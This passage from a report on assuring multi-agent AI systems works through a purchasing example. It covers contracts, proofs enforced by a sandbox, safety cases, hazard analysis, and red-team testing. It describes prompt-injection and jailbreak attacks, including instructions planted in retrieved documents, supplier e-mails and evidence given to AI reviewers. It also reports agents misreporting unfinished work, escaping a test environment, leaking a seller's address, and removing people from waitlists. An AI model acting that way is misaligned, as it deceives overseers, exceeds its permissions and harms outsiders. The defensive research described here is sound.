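| Execution | Does each action stay within the limits? | The actions as they happen | The payment tool checks the amount, the account and whether the company has already paid |

Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. Each layer can also pass limits down, and the strictest limit applies. When a lower layer can't continue safely, it reports back so that the system can make a new plan.

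Bensalem and colleagues claim that at least three layers are needed. They count any single component that makes these checks in sequence as three hidden layers, so it is hard to imagine a counterexample. Their practical reason for separating the layers is more persuasive: an auditor can estimate each layer's reliability only if its verdicts are visible.

The proposal also covers only a single agent. With several agents, a request that looks authorised may have come from another agent that an attacker deceived. Bensalem and colleagues therefore suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person. The credentials described earlier, whose permissions narrow at each delegation, would provide part of that trace.

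### Adding up the chances of failure

Contracts for agents usually have to be probabilistic, because the same request can produce different plans. Let *I*, *O* and *E* be the events that the intent, operating-conditions and execution layers each deliver their guarantee. The chain rule gives the probability that all three do:

P(*I* and *O* and *E*) = P(*I*) · P(*O* | *I*) · P(*E* | *I* and *O*)

P(*O* | *I*) is the probability that the operating-conditions layer works when the intent layer has worked. The formula is exact whether or not the layers' failures are related, but the company can use it only if it has tested the layers in sequence.

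If the company knows only each layer's separate failure rate, *q*, it can still calculate a lower limit:

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ)

This covers the worst case, in which each failure spoils a different task. Three layers that each work with probability 0.99 all work with probability at least 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. The same formula applies to the steps of a long task, so 100 steps at 0.999 all succeed with probability at least 0.90. A company with 1,200 orders a year could then have errors in as many as 120 of them. To guarantee 0.99 for the whole task, each of the 100 steps would need to reach 0.9999. For 1,000 steps at 0.999, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

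Bensalem and colleagues compare the two formulas using assumed figures for a care robot. Its three layers work with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the lower limit on the probability that all three work is 0.77. If the intent layer removes many of the plans that would have caused trouble later, the other two layers might work with probabilities 0.94 and 0.96 on the cases that reach them. The chain rule then gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.86. A designer who measured these conditional probabilities could therefore justify a claim of about 0.86 instead of 0.77 for the same robot.

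Their example also shows why it makes sense to spend money on the weakest layer. If the operating-conditions layer falls to 0.75, the lower limit drops to 0.62. Improving both other layers to 0.99 then raises the limit only to 0.73.

All these calculations are valid only if the rates were estimated on tasks like those in deployment. They also apply to only one version of the model, so the company needs new estimates when the developer replaces that version.

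### When parts share a base model

Multiplying the success rates of three layers at 0.99 each gives 0.99³ ≈ 0.9703, barely above the lower limit of 0.97. If the layers share a base model and tend to fail on the same tasks, the system's true success rate is higher, up to 0.99, so multiplication slightly underestimates it.

The dangerous case is a backup, where harm occurs only if every check fails. Suppose the payments agent and a reviewer agent each miss 1% of fraudulent invoices. Multiplying the rates suggests that both miss only one in 10,000. But suppose they run on the same base model, and 0.8% of fraudulent invoices are of a kind that the model never recognises. Both agents miss all of those. To reach 1% overall, each misses about 0.2% of the rest, and they do so independently. The chance that both miss an invoice is then

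0.008 + 0.992 × 0.002² ≈ 0.008,

or about one in 125. That is 80 times the multiplied figure. A third agent on the same model would bring the multiplied figure down to one in a million but leave the true one at about one in 125.

Without evidence about how the failures overlap, the company can claim only that the two checks together are at least as good as the better one alone. To claim more, it should test the reviewer on invoices that have already fooled the payments agent. In this example, the test would show that the reviewer misses 80% of them and so adds little.

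Using a different model for the reviewer helps, but probably less than one would hope. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in Dziemian and colleagues' competition were far more likely than the average attempt to work on other models too. Bensalem and colleagues expect such overlap because leading models share much of their training data and all the layers process the same plan. They suggest basing the last check on something separate from the language model. For the purchasing company, this could be ordinary code that compares each invoice with the original order.

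### A proof for every action

For some properties, a proof can replace a probability. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must prove that an action respects an agreed contract before the action can run. The contract is a set of precise clauses that must hold at every moment. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which controls all its tools. The agent submits a proof, written in a formal language, with each tool call. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message and can try again.

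The agent does not choose what it has to prove. The Airlock derives that statement from the contract, from a description of everything the tool might do, and from what the agent can see. Let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies the clauses, and *D*(*s*, *s*′) that a call starting in *s* could lead to *s*′, either during the call or at its end. For every state *s* that satisfies *C* and fits what the agent sees, the agent must prove that

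*D*(*s*, *s*′) implies *C*(*s*′) for every *s*′.

It must also prove that at least one such *s*′ exists. Otherwise, a call outside the tool's description would pass automatically, because there would be no outcome to check.

Suppose the purchasing system has a daily limit of €2,000, has already committed €1,500, and may still owe up to €50 for delivery of an earlier order. An order for €460 might fit, but the total could reach €2,010, so there is no valid proof that it stays within the limit, and the Airlock refuses it. An order for €440 passes because the total can't exceed €1,990. The agent can choose its own orders as long as it can supply a valid proof for each one.

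Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the design with an imagined travel agent whose contract sets a €2,000 budget, requires hotels rated at least 7, and allows the client's passport to go only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. An AI model that both parties chose in advance then rates the hotel 5, and repeating the query returns the recorded rating. Later, a malicious e-mail instructs the agent to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks that call without having to recognise the e-mail as an attack.

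The main theorem covers every agent, including a malicious one. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every operation the Airlock runs keeps them satisfied, so they always hold. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their proofs by computer. The result depends on seven assumptions, and the table shows ways they could fail in the purchasing system.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
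|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The tool descriptions cover everything that can happen | The bank charges a fee that the description leaves out |
| The Airlock's own routine starts the contract safely and keeps to the clauses between calls | The routine cancels an order and incurs a charge that breaks the daily limit |
| The Airlock runs as designed | Someone changes the amount after the proof check |
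| The system's records match the world | The bank has made a payment that the records don't show |
| The clauses are enough to give the intended protection | The daily limit counts payments but not unpaid orders |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent finds the banking password in a file |

The first four assumptions ensure that the system's records always satisfy the clauses. The next two extend this result from the records to the world, and the last makes it hold whichever agent is inside the system. None of them requires the agent to be honest or competent. But the last assumption is hard to meet with a capable model, since OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July through an unknown flaw.

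The design also allows developers to reuse proofs. A payment module and a booking module can each come with proofs about their tools, and a further theorem shows that these proofs remain valid together if running one module changes the other only in ways the other's proofs already allow for. Two payment services that draw on the same account could violate this condition if each module's proofs assume that nothing else changes the balance. Developers still have to check how the modules interact, but they don't have to redo every proof for each combination. Limits that span several modules, such as one budget for two payment services, need their own clause.

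The proof does not show that the agent will finish its task, since an Airlock that refused every call would also satisfy the safety theorem. It also doesn't rule out two parties agreeing on a contract that harms someone else. Nor does it cover disclosure to the model developer. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives whatever the agent sees, even if no tool discloses it. The paper covers one agent under one contract, and it does not measure how often agents can find the proofs they need or how long that takes.

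The purchasing company may not need proofs for its basic limits, because ordinary code can check an account against a list or an amount against a cap. Proofs become more useful when a limit depends on many pending orders and uncertain charges, since the designer doesn't have to work out in advance which actions are safe. Proofs could also help two companies whose agents trade with each other. Neither company would have to trust the other's agent, and the Airlock could hold the payment until the supplier's agent proved that it had met the agreed conditions.

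### Can anyone write the contracts?

One objection is that nobody can write a precise contract for an open-ended task. "Find us a good supplier" has no exact definition, and an agent can satisfy every clause of a contract without doing what the user wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. An agent could book a useless trip under this contract even with a valid proof for every step.

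Ciliberto and colleagues propose making the clauses easier to write. AI agents could draft them, explain them in ordinary language, and search for bad outcomes that the draft would allow, such as the mismatched trip. Companies could reuse reviewed templates for common tasks. Where a clause needs judgement, the parties could appoint a fixed expert, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, and accept its decision. These ideas are reasonable, but the researchers have not yet evaluated them.

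Relying on the expert weakens the guarantee, because the proof shows only that the expert gave a particular answer. A hotel could write its description to win a high rating, much as an attacker writes an e-mail to fool an agent. The company would then need to measure how often the expert is wrong, so the guarantee would again depend on the probabilities that the proof was meant to replace.

The objection is strongest for contracts that try to define success. A safety contract only has to define what must never happen, which can be simple even when the task is complex. The company can't define a good supplier, but it can require that payments go only to accounts on finance's list and stay below €2,000 a day. A clause against posting to outside websites would have contained the agents in the UK institute's test, although their task was open-ended. Such a clause would also block useful posts,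 so a simple contract is likely to prevent more useful work as tasks become more open-ended.

Some harms are hard to rule out with precise clauses because they depend on what a text means. A contract can keep a passport secret because the agent can send the document without reading it. A supplier's confidential price is harder to protect, since the search agent has to read it to compare offers. The agent could later reveal the price in an e-mail to a rival without copying any numbers, for example by writing that the rival would need to go "about a tenth lower". A simple rule about recipients or file names could prevent this only by stopping the agent from writing to suppliers at all.

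The company could instead have the agent fill in a form with a catalogue number, a quantity and a delivery date, and let ordinary code write the e-mail. The company would then lose the ability to negotiate in free text. If it values negotiation more than certainty about leaks, it will have to use a model to check the e-mails, and it will have to estimate how many leaks that model would miss.

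## Writing the safety argument for the whole system

Contracts and probability limits connect some parts of the purchasing system, but someone still has to show that the whole system is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the argument for this so that others can check it. The British nuclear industry adopted formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Rail, aviation and other industries followed, partly in response to disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

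### What a safety case contains

Hawkins uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and each term needs a definition. The design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have made every risk as low as reasonably practicable. In British practice, they can stop when the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The argument then divides into a sub-claim for each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The division continues until evidence, such as a test result, can support each claim directly.

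Hawkins keeps the argument about risk separate from the reasons to trust the evidence. In the purchasing system, "the payment tool rejects unlisted accounts" is part of the risk argument, while "the testers used the version that is now running" is a reason to trust the evidence. Mixing the two makes it hard for readers to find the explanation of how each hazard is controlled.

A good safety case also records doubts that could defeat it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. A rebutting doubt is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a bank record of a payment to an unlisted account. An undercutting doubt weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, such as finding that the testers used an old version of the tool. Hawkins recommends looking for doubts after writing each level of claims, while the answers can still change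 the design.

### Finding the hazards before writing the claims

Feakins and colleagues object that many safety cases for advanced AI start too late. The developer tests a finished model, finds no unacceptable behaviour and argues that it is safe to release. Aircraft makers also test before release, but their safety case also covers the design decisions that make a crash unlikely. Designers need to know the hazards before they can make those decisions.

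*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking at the whole system around an agent instead of starting with a list of the agent's weaknesses. It borrows a distinction from research on human error. The person approach is to blame and retrain whoever made a mistake, which for an agent means retraining the model. The system approach is to assume that people will make mistakes and change their surroundings to limit the harm.

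Bellay and colleagues match twelve common causes of human error to faults in agents. For example, a worker under pressure may report unfinished work as done, much as an agent may complete two steps of a five-step task but report completing all five. The paper does not test these ideas, and the comparison has limits. Copies of one model share blind spots in a way that human workers rarely do, which if anything makes the system approach more important for agents.

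The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) into four steps. Analysts decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could cause them, diagram the controllers and what they control, look for unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen.

The purchasing company might want to avoid losing money, missing deliveries its workshop needs, and leaking suppliers' confidential prices. A hazard is a system state that would lead to such a loss in the worst conditions, and designers should have some control over that state. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can control the release of radioactive material. Similarly, the company can't keep criminals out of a supplier's mailbox, but it can control when money leaves its own account.

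In the loop that pays invoices, the payments agent is the controller and its control action is a request to pay. The feedback is the bank's reply, which reaches the agent through the payment tool. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways a control action can be hazardous. The table applies them to this loop.

| Problem with the action | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
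| Missing when needed | The agent never pays for delivered filters, and the supplier stops delivering | A timer outside the agent alerts a buyer to overdue invoices |
| Given when it does harm | The agent pays an invoice that the company has already paid | The payment tool allows one payment per invoice |
| Too early or too late | The agent pays before the filters arrive | The payment tool waits for the workshop's delivery record |
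| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A monthly payment continues after the company cancels the order | Every recurring payment has an end date |

The last step is to explain how each problem could arise. Thomas notes that accidents often happen when the controller has a wrong picture of what it controls. Suppose the payment tool marks an invoice as paid only when the bank confirms the transfer. The tool sends €418 and the bank transfers the money, but the bank's confirmation gets lost. The payments agent reports a failure and the orchestrator obtains a new permit. The tool finds no confirmed payment and sends another €418. The agents, the tool and the bank have all followed their specifications, so testing each one separately would miss the fault. The tool should record "sent, outcome unknown" before it contacts the bank, and refuse a second payment until someone has checked the account.

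Feedback can also arrive too late to be useful. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, modelled from public documents. It found that monitoring delays could make otherwise sound controls ineffective. With the purchasing company's one-day delay on payments, a payment requested on Friday afternoon would go out on Saturday, but the buyer would not see it until Monday. The delay should therefore count only working days.

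Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards. The purchasing company should therefore keep a log of the hazards it finds and ask someone outside the project to repeat the analysis.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn the resulting requirements into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. In its example, a calendar agent moves a meeting that clashes with a medical appointment and reveals the reason in an e-mail to a colleague. The paper derives a rule that blocks the agent from e-mailing event details to anyone who should not see them. Other rules require an action, such as notifying every participant after a change. The purchasing company needs a rule of this second kind for overdue invoices, because blocking the agent's actions cannot get an invoice paid.

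Doshi and colleagues checked their rules with a program that searches every possible sequence of actions up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks when the rules were not applied and none when they were. The check used a simplified model of the agent's tools, and the rules work only if the data has the right privacy labels.

### The case for the purchasing system

With the hazards known, the company and its suppliers can write a top claim that names the use, the setting and the harm:

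*When the purchasing system, in its tested configuration, orders catalogue parts from suppliers that have been on finance's list for at least 30 days, it pays only accounts that finance has confirmed, pays out at most €2,000 a day, and makes a wrong payment on fewer than 2% of orders.*

A payment is wrong if it does not match what the manager requested and the supplier delivered. The claim doesn't cover leaks of confidential prices, which need a separate argument. The table divides the claim into one sub-claim for each level and one for the interfaces between them. The test results are invented.

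| Level | Sub-claim | Evidence | Owner | Assumption taken from another party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model misreads supplier text, or obeys an instruction hidden in it, on fewer than 1% of orders | 300 test orders, some with hostile e-mails, and no failures | Model developer | The software firm keeps the injection probes on and uses only the tested version |
| Agent to agent | The agents distort an order as they pass it on in fewer than 1% of cases, and none can exceed its permit | 300 complete test orders with no distortion, and rejection of every forged permit | Software firm | The cloud company keeps the keys that sign permits out of the agents' reach |
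| Agent to environment | Money leaves only through the payment tool, which pays the ordered amount once, after delivery, to a listed account and within the caps | 2,000 rejected requests to pay other accounts, and tests with lost bank replies | Purchasing company | The software firm gives the bank's access key to the payment tool and nothing else |
| Interfaces | The assumptions above hold in the connected system, and no combination of permissions gets round the controls | A calculation of what the combined permissions allow, and a trial that breaks each assumption in turn | Software firm | The other parties give notice before they change a model, service or permission |

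The parts of the top claim about accounts and the daily total depend on the payment tool's code, so they don't require an estimate of how often the model makes mistakes, but the 2% limit does. Each of the two sets of 300 tests without a failure supports a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and in the worst case the two rates add up to 2%. The chances that the estimates are wrong also add up, as Huang (2026) shows in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, so confidence in the 2% limit is at least 90%, not 95%. At 1,200 orders a year, this limit allows nearly 24 wrong payments. The company should decide whether that is acceptable before it sees the test results.

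The case should also record the doubts about this calculation. The test e-mails may be easier to resist than a real fraudster's, and the 300 tests may not be independent. In recordings that Huang analysed, a telecom agent never broke one rule in 456 runs, but these were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Counting every run as a separate test gives an upper limit of 0.66% on the rate of violations, while counting each task once gives 2.6%. If the model developer's 300 tests had been 75 orders run four times each, counting each order once would raise its limit from 1% to about 4%.

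One false assumption can leave the top claim unsupported. Suppose an engineer at the software firm turns on detailed logging to trace a fault, and the logs now contain the bank's access key. The search agent can read the logs and send web requests, so it could pay anyone directly from the company's account. The 2,000 test results are still correct, but they concern a tool that payments can now bypass. The environment sub-claim is therefore false, and the top claim is no longer supported on any of its three points, even if the agent never uses the key. The purchasing company owns the sub-claim but may not know it is false, because the company has changed nothing. The engineer can at least see from the written assumption whom to inform.

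*When the model changes.* Huang defines a deployment as a combination of model, prompt, policies, tools, permissions and environment. Evidence about one combination does not carry over to another without a further argument. If the developer replaces the model, the owners have to go through the case again:

- The model developer repeats all 300 tests for the model sub-claim.
- The software firm repeats the 300 complete orders, because the new model may summarise them differently. The forged-permit results still apply, because ordinary code checks the permits.
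- The results for the payment tool also still apply. But the purchasing company has to repeat its search for ways round the tool, since a more capable model may find one that the old model missed.
- The permissions calculation stands if nobody has changed a permission. The software firm still has to repeat the trial of each assumption, partly because probes designed for the old model may work less well with the new one.

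Until the tests are complete, the company has no support for the 2% rate, so it could have a buyer approve every order.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a reusable argument for such updates. It includes a comparison showing no statistically significant decline in safety from the previous version, but that comparison is too weak on its own. If the old model failed none of 300 tests and the new one failed three, the difference would not be statistically significant. But the new result would only support a failure rate below about 2.6%, which is not enough for the 1% sub-claim. The argument also requires safety indicators to stay within predefined limits, which would catch the problem if the company set those limits to match its claims.

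### How far published cases go

Most published cases and templates cover less than this example. *A Structured Approach* compares several earlier ones that each deal with a narrow set of risks, including a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability and a sketch of an argument that controls around an agent are adequate. Feakins and colleagues present a diagram of a case about two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Their case includes evidence from development through operation but is mainly about the model.

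The worked example in *A Structured Approach* is closest to the purchasing system. In a government pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of two people who scored suppliers' tenders. No definitive correct scores existed, so the claim was that a person and the AI together were at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency averaged 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it. The difference is less than half a tender, so it can't show that the AI was better. Consistency also doesn't show that the scores were right. A similar comparison could still help the purchasing company, whose 2% limit would be easier to defend if its human buyers made mistakes on 3% of orders.

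Huang's framework covers one agent and its tools in more detail. It separates requirements that the evidence establishes from those that some method addresses but the evidence falls short, and those that no method addresses. The telecom agent followed seven of twenty rules in every recorded run. In 30 runs it restored a phone line after seeing that the contract had ended, which a rule forbids, and the benchmark scored 22 of those runs as successes. A check before each action would have blocked all 30, but the guarantee applies only to a system that has the check. It also covers only what the records show, so an out-of-date record could still mislead the agent. Huang's methods together found no fault in 49 runs, but Huang does not count this as evidence that those runs were compliant.

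*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) includes trust between agents. It surveys power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and finds similar gaps in all four, such as the lack of standard tests for trustworthiness. It recommends graded certification like that in aviation, but this is a plan for future assurance, not a safety case for a particular system.

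None of these works makes a safety argument covering all three levels of one deployed system. They include the least about what agents pass to each other, so the purchasing company and its suppliers would have to write much of that part of the argument themselves.

### Objections to safety cases

A British Nimrod military aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006 despite having a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's review called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as Hawkins reports, and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. Nancy Leveson, whose accident model underlies STPA, criticises safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. They also often have a stake in the conclusion. Kelly (2003) describes how European regulators shifted the job of making the argument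 to developers and operators.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development. This is good practice, but their reply doesn't show that companies under pressure to release a product will follow it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins acknowledge that it is largely unknown whether safety activities are effective and worth their cost. The company buying the system could at least pay an outsider to argue that it is unsafe, for a fee that does not depend on the conclusion.

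An outsider may lack the access to do this well. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps in what AI companies publish about their safety arrangements. For example, the documents described a power to pause or restrict a system without naming who held it. The companies may have filled such gaps internally, but an outside reviewer can't tell. The purchasing company's reviewer could test a copy of the harness but probably could not inspect the model's training. The case should therefore show which evidence the reviewer checked and which they accepted on trust.

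Critics also object that safety cases do not capture confidence and uncertainty well, as *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes. In the purchasing case, the 90% figure accounts only for chance variation from sampling in two sets of tests. Nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability that the list of permissions is complete, or that the test e-mails resemble real fraud. Multiplying guesses for these would give a precise number with little meaning. Huang instead proposes labelling each result by what it can support, for example an exact guarantee under stated assumptions, a result on a named set of tests, or an upper limit on a risk. A manager would then see that the payment cap has firmer support than the error rate, and could choose a cap that the company can afford even if the error rate is wrong.

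### Reviewing the case with AI

Long safety cases are slow to review. Yu and colleagues note that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers do, and they may check the presentation instead of the argument.

Yu and colleagues therefore turned established review criteria into formal rules and had four AI models apply them to cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 performed best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found and described some real weaknesses, but they also invented facts and made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. All four models are much older than today's best, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

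AI can also help earlier, when analysts look for hazards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) finds language models effective at working through a checklist of unsafe control actions. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds further hazards, such as someone tampering with a system's description to steer the analysis, or the tool sending out a report before anyone has resolved its errors. A supplier could similarly hide an instruction to an AI reviewer in the evidence it submits.

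Reviewers would still need to inspect the system even with a better model. An AI reviewer that reads only the safety case could notice that nobody has tested who can read the bank's access key, but it would need access to the logs to discover that the key is in them.

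## Testing the whole system before it is deployed

Logs like these exist only once someone has run the complete system. On 14 October 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, which gives companies that have never tested an agent somewhere to start. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists its four steps: identifying the risks, designing tests, analysing the results and logs, then monitoring and retesting the system. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA consulted government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

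### From risks to tests

The hazard analysis for the safety case already gives the purchasing company a list of risks. Singapore AISI suggests adding to such a list by asking which risks the existing safeguards don't cover, and what would happen if a safeguard failed. The list should also include harm to outsiders during ordinary work, which a list of possible attacks would miss because such harm can happen without an attacker. Chee describes a case in Canada in which Meta's Muse agent gave out a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without the seller's knowledge.

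The tests then need to resemble real use and cover its variety. Suppose the software firm sorts orders by five kinds of part, four kinds of supplier message (ordinary, ambiguous, mistaken and fraudulent) and three states of the tools (working, slow and failing). This gives 60 combinations, or 300 tests with five for each combination. Singapore AISI recommends running a small sample first, because early problems are often in the tests themselves.

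The firm also needs to set pass marks in advance. For some failures, such as a payment to an account that finance never confirmed, a single case should stop the deployment until the firm has fixed the cause and repeated the test. For others, such as ordering a slightly unsuitable filter, nobody can name a correct limit, so Singapore AISI suggests comparing the system with its previous version or with people who do the same job.

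### Why the final result is not enough

Chee also describes an agent in Australia that was booking a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only for the booking would miss the removal. Similarly, the purchasing system's ledger would show the correct €418 paid to the correct account even if the search agent had shown one supplier's quote to another to get a better price.

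For this reason, testers who use the kit examine the agent's whole trajectory: which tools it used, what it read, what it decided and whether it kept to its permissions. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Testing Multi-Turn Agent Trajectories in CI* (2026) cites the AgenTest study, in which about 60% of logic bugs in multi-turn agents left no errors in the final database. That share depends on which bugs the study collected, so it doesn't predict the share in any particular system. But even a much smaller share would be a good reason not to judge a system that handles money by its final state alone.

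Grading the trajectory does not require the agent to follow one exact path, since the search agent may reasonably read suppliers' pages in any order. Testers can list the steps that must happen, fix their order and allow anything harmless in between. For a payment, the list might be:

1. Read the workshop's delivery record for invoice 2217.
2. Find the supplier on finance's list.
3. Pay invoice 2217 to that supplier.

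The invoice numbers have to match as well as the steps. An agent that confirms the delivery for invoice 2271 and then pays invoice 2217 fails, even though it called the right tools in the right order.

Ordinary code is the best grader for a check like this because it compares numbers exactly. According to the briefing, AI judges (models that grade other models) often miss swapped identifiers in tool calls. But testers need an AI judge or a person to decide whether an e-mail hints at a confidential price, because code can't do this.

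Two studies measured how often AI judges and people disagree. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint testing exercise by government AI safety institutes. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with human graders about whether an agent had passed in 15–36% of tasks, and the other in 23–41%. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI judge with people on 99 outputs from an NVIDIA research assistant. Each output was scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judge matched the human score 76.8% of the time. It underestimated an attack's success in 14.1% of cases and overestimated it in 9.1%. The judges in the joint exercise were also usually more lenient than people, though not in Mandarin Chinese.

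Some of the disagreements came from unclear definitions. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people marked this as a failure, but some judges marked it as a pass because the harm was incomplete. Other disagreements were mistakes by the judges, such as treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The judges' instructions also made them work out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew, so the French team wrote a version without that step. People also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor, so some of the measured error reflects doubt about the right answer.

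### Disturbing the system on purpose

Even a large set of realistic orders may include few in which a tool fails halfway through. In fault injection, testers cause such failures deliberately and watch what happens. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes a way to do this for systems of several agents.

The harness first records every step of a run. Each record contains the agent and its role, the action and what it returned, links to the evidence behind any claim, and the results of automatic checks. Paduraru and colleagues call these checks contracts, but they are simpler than the assume-guarantee contracts described earlier. Each is a condition a program can test on one step or on the whole run, such as "a verification step comes shortly before any payment".

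Testers then disturb a tool, a retrieved document or the agents' memory. The table gives an example of each for the purchasing system.

| What the testers disturb | Fault | The system contains it if | It spreads if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Finance's list arrives as last week's copy, which includes a supplier that finance has since removed | The payment tool notices the date and refuses to pay | The supplier gets paid |
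| Document | A price page omits the delivery charge | The search agent marks the total as incomplete | The orchestrator chooses this supplier as the cheapest |
| Memory | A stored note says that a supplier's discount is 15%, not 5% | The search agent checks the note against the latest quote | The orchestrator requests a permit for the wrong amount |

Containment has a precise definition. If a fault occurs at step *t*, the system must detect it at some step *t*′ and respond at some step *t*″, where

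*t* ≤ *t*′ ≤ *t* + *w* and *t*′ ≤ *t*″ ≤ *t*′ + *w*′.

The testers choose the limits *w* and *w*′. The response might be to try again, use another source or ask a person. The final result must also pass all the other checks.

Suppose the altered discount enters the search agent's context at step 1, and the testers have set *w* to 5. The search agent repeats the figure at step 3. The orchestrator calculates €374 for the forty filters instead of €418 and obtains a permit for that amount. At step 9 the payment tool compares the permit with the supplier's invoice and refuses to pay. The system has made no wrong payment, so a test of the outcome would record a success. But it detected the fault three steps after the limit set by *w*, and the record shows that the search agent was the first to pass the fault on. The firm now knows where to add an earlier check, which matters because the next false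 note might concern something the payment tool doesn't compare.

Paduraru and colleagues also propose an automatic search for the smallest disturbance that causes a failure. A disturbance's size rises with the number of words changed, the number of faults triggered and their severity. A failure caused by one altered word in a note is more worrying than one that requires three services to break at once. The search saves the random seed, the tools' replies and the sequence of faults so that engineers can replay the failure after each repair. A model running on its developer's servers may still answer differently each time, so engineers may have to replay the failure several times.

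The paper describes the method and how to measure it but reports no results, because the full study was still under way. It therefore doesn't show how many faults the method finds that ordinary tests would miss.

### Following an attack through a working system

NVIDIA's case study includes results for a related method. NVIDIA's AI-Q research assistant searches a company's documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a final report. The stages always run in the same order, and the tools have read-only access.

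If a tester hides an instruction in one of the documents an assistant searches and the final report shows no effect, the model may have resisted the instruction, or the search may never have found the document. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by inserting the malicious text directly after the search, as if the assistant had just retrieved it, and then measuring its effect at three later stages. This method shows what happens after the assistant retrieves a malicious document, but not how often it would retrieve one.

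The test used 22 scenarios, such as adding a phishing link to a medical report, with 21 attacks for each. Each attack was run five times, for 2,310 runs in total, and each run was scored from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success). When the attack came from retrieved text, the average score fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. When it came from the user's own request, the score barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.44. Rewriting a report several times apparently removes much of the material that doesn't belong in it, but keeps a harmful request from the user because that request determines what the report is about.

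The fall from 0.38 to 0.17 would be less reassuring in a system whose agents can act before the last stage. If a planted instruction made the purchasing company's search agent send an e-mail, the later agents could not take it back. Testing only the final output would also make the search agent look more cautious than it is, because that output also reflects the caution of the later stages.

In 19 of the 22 scenarios, at least one attack succeeded completely. For a few scenarios involving unwanted links or phrases, Ghosh and colleagues told the final stage not to include such material. This roughly halved the average score, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario.

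A separate experiment used 2,200 harmful requests in 11 categories. Without added defences, 24.0% succeeded, compared with 3.7% when the system had stricter instructions and a small model screened the final stage. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but the exact figures depend on which model judged the results. Ghosh and colleagues considered three candidates, whose verdicts matched only 66% of the time, and chose the one with the fewest false alarms on runs that people had checked.

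NVIDIA tested its own product, which is a reason for caution, but it has published more than 10,000 records of the runs for others to examine. The study covers attacks and misuse but not accidental errors.

### What nine testing teams learned

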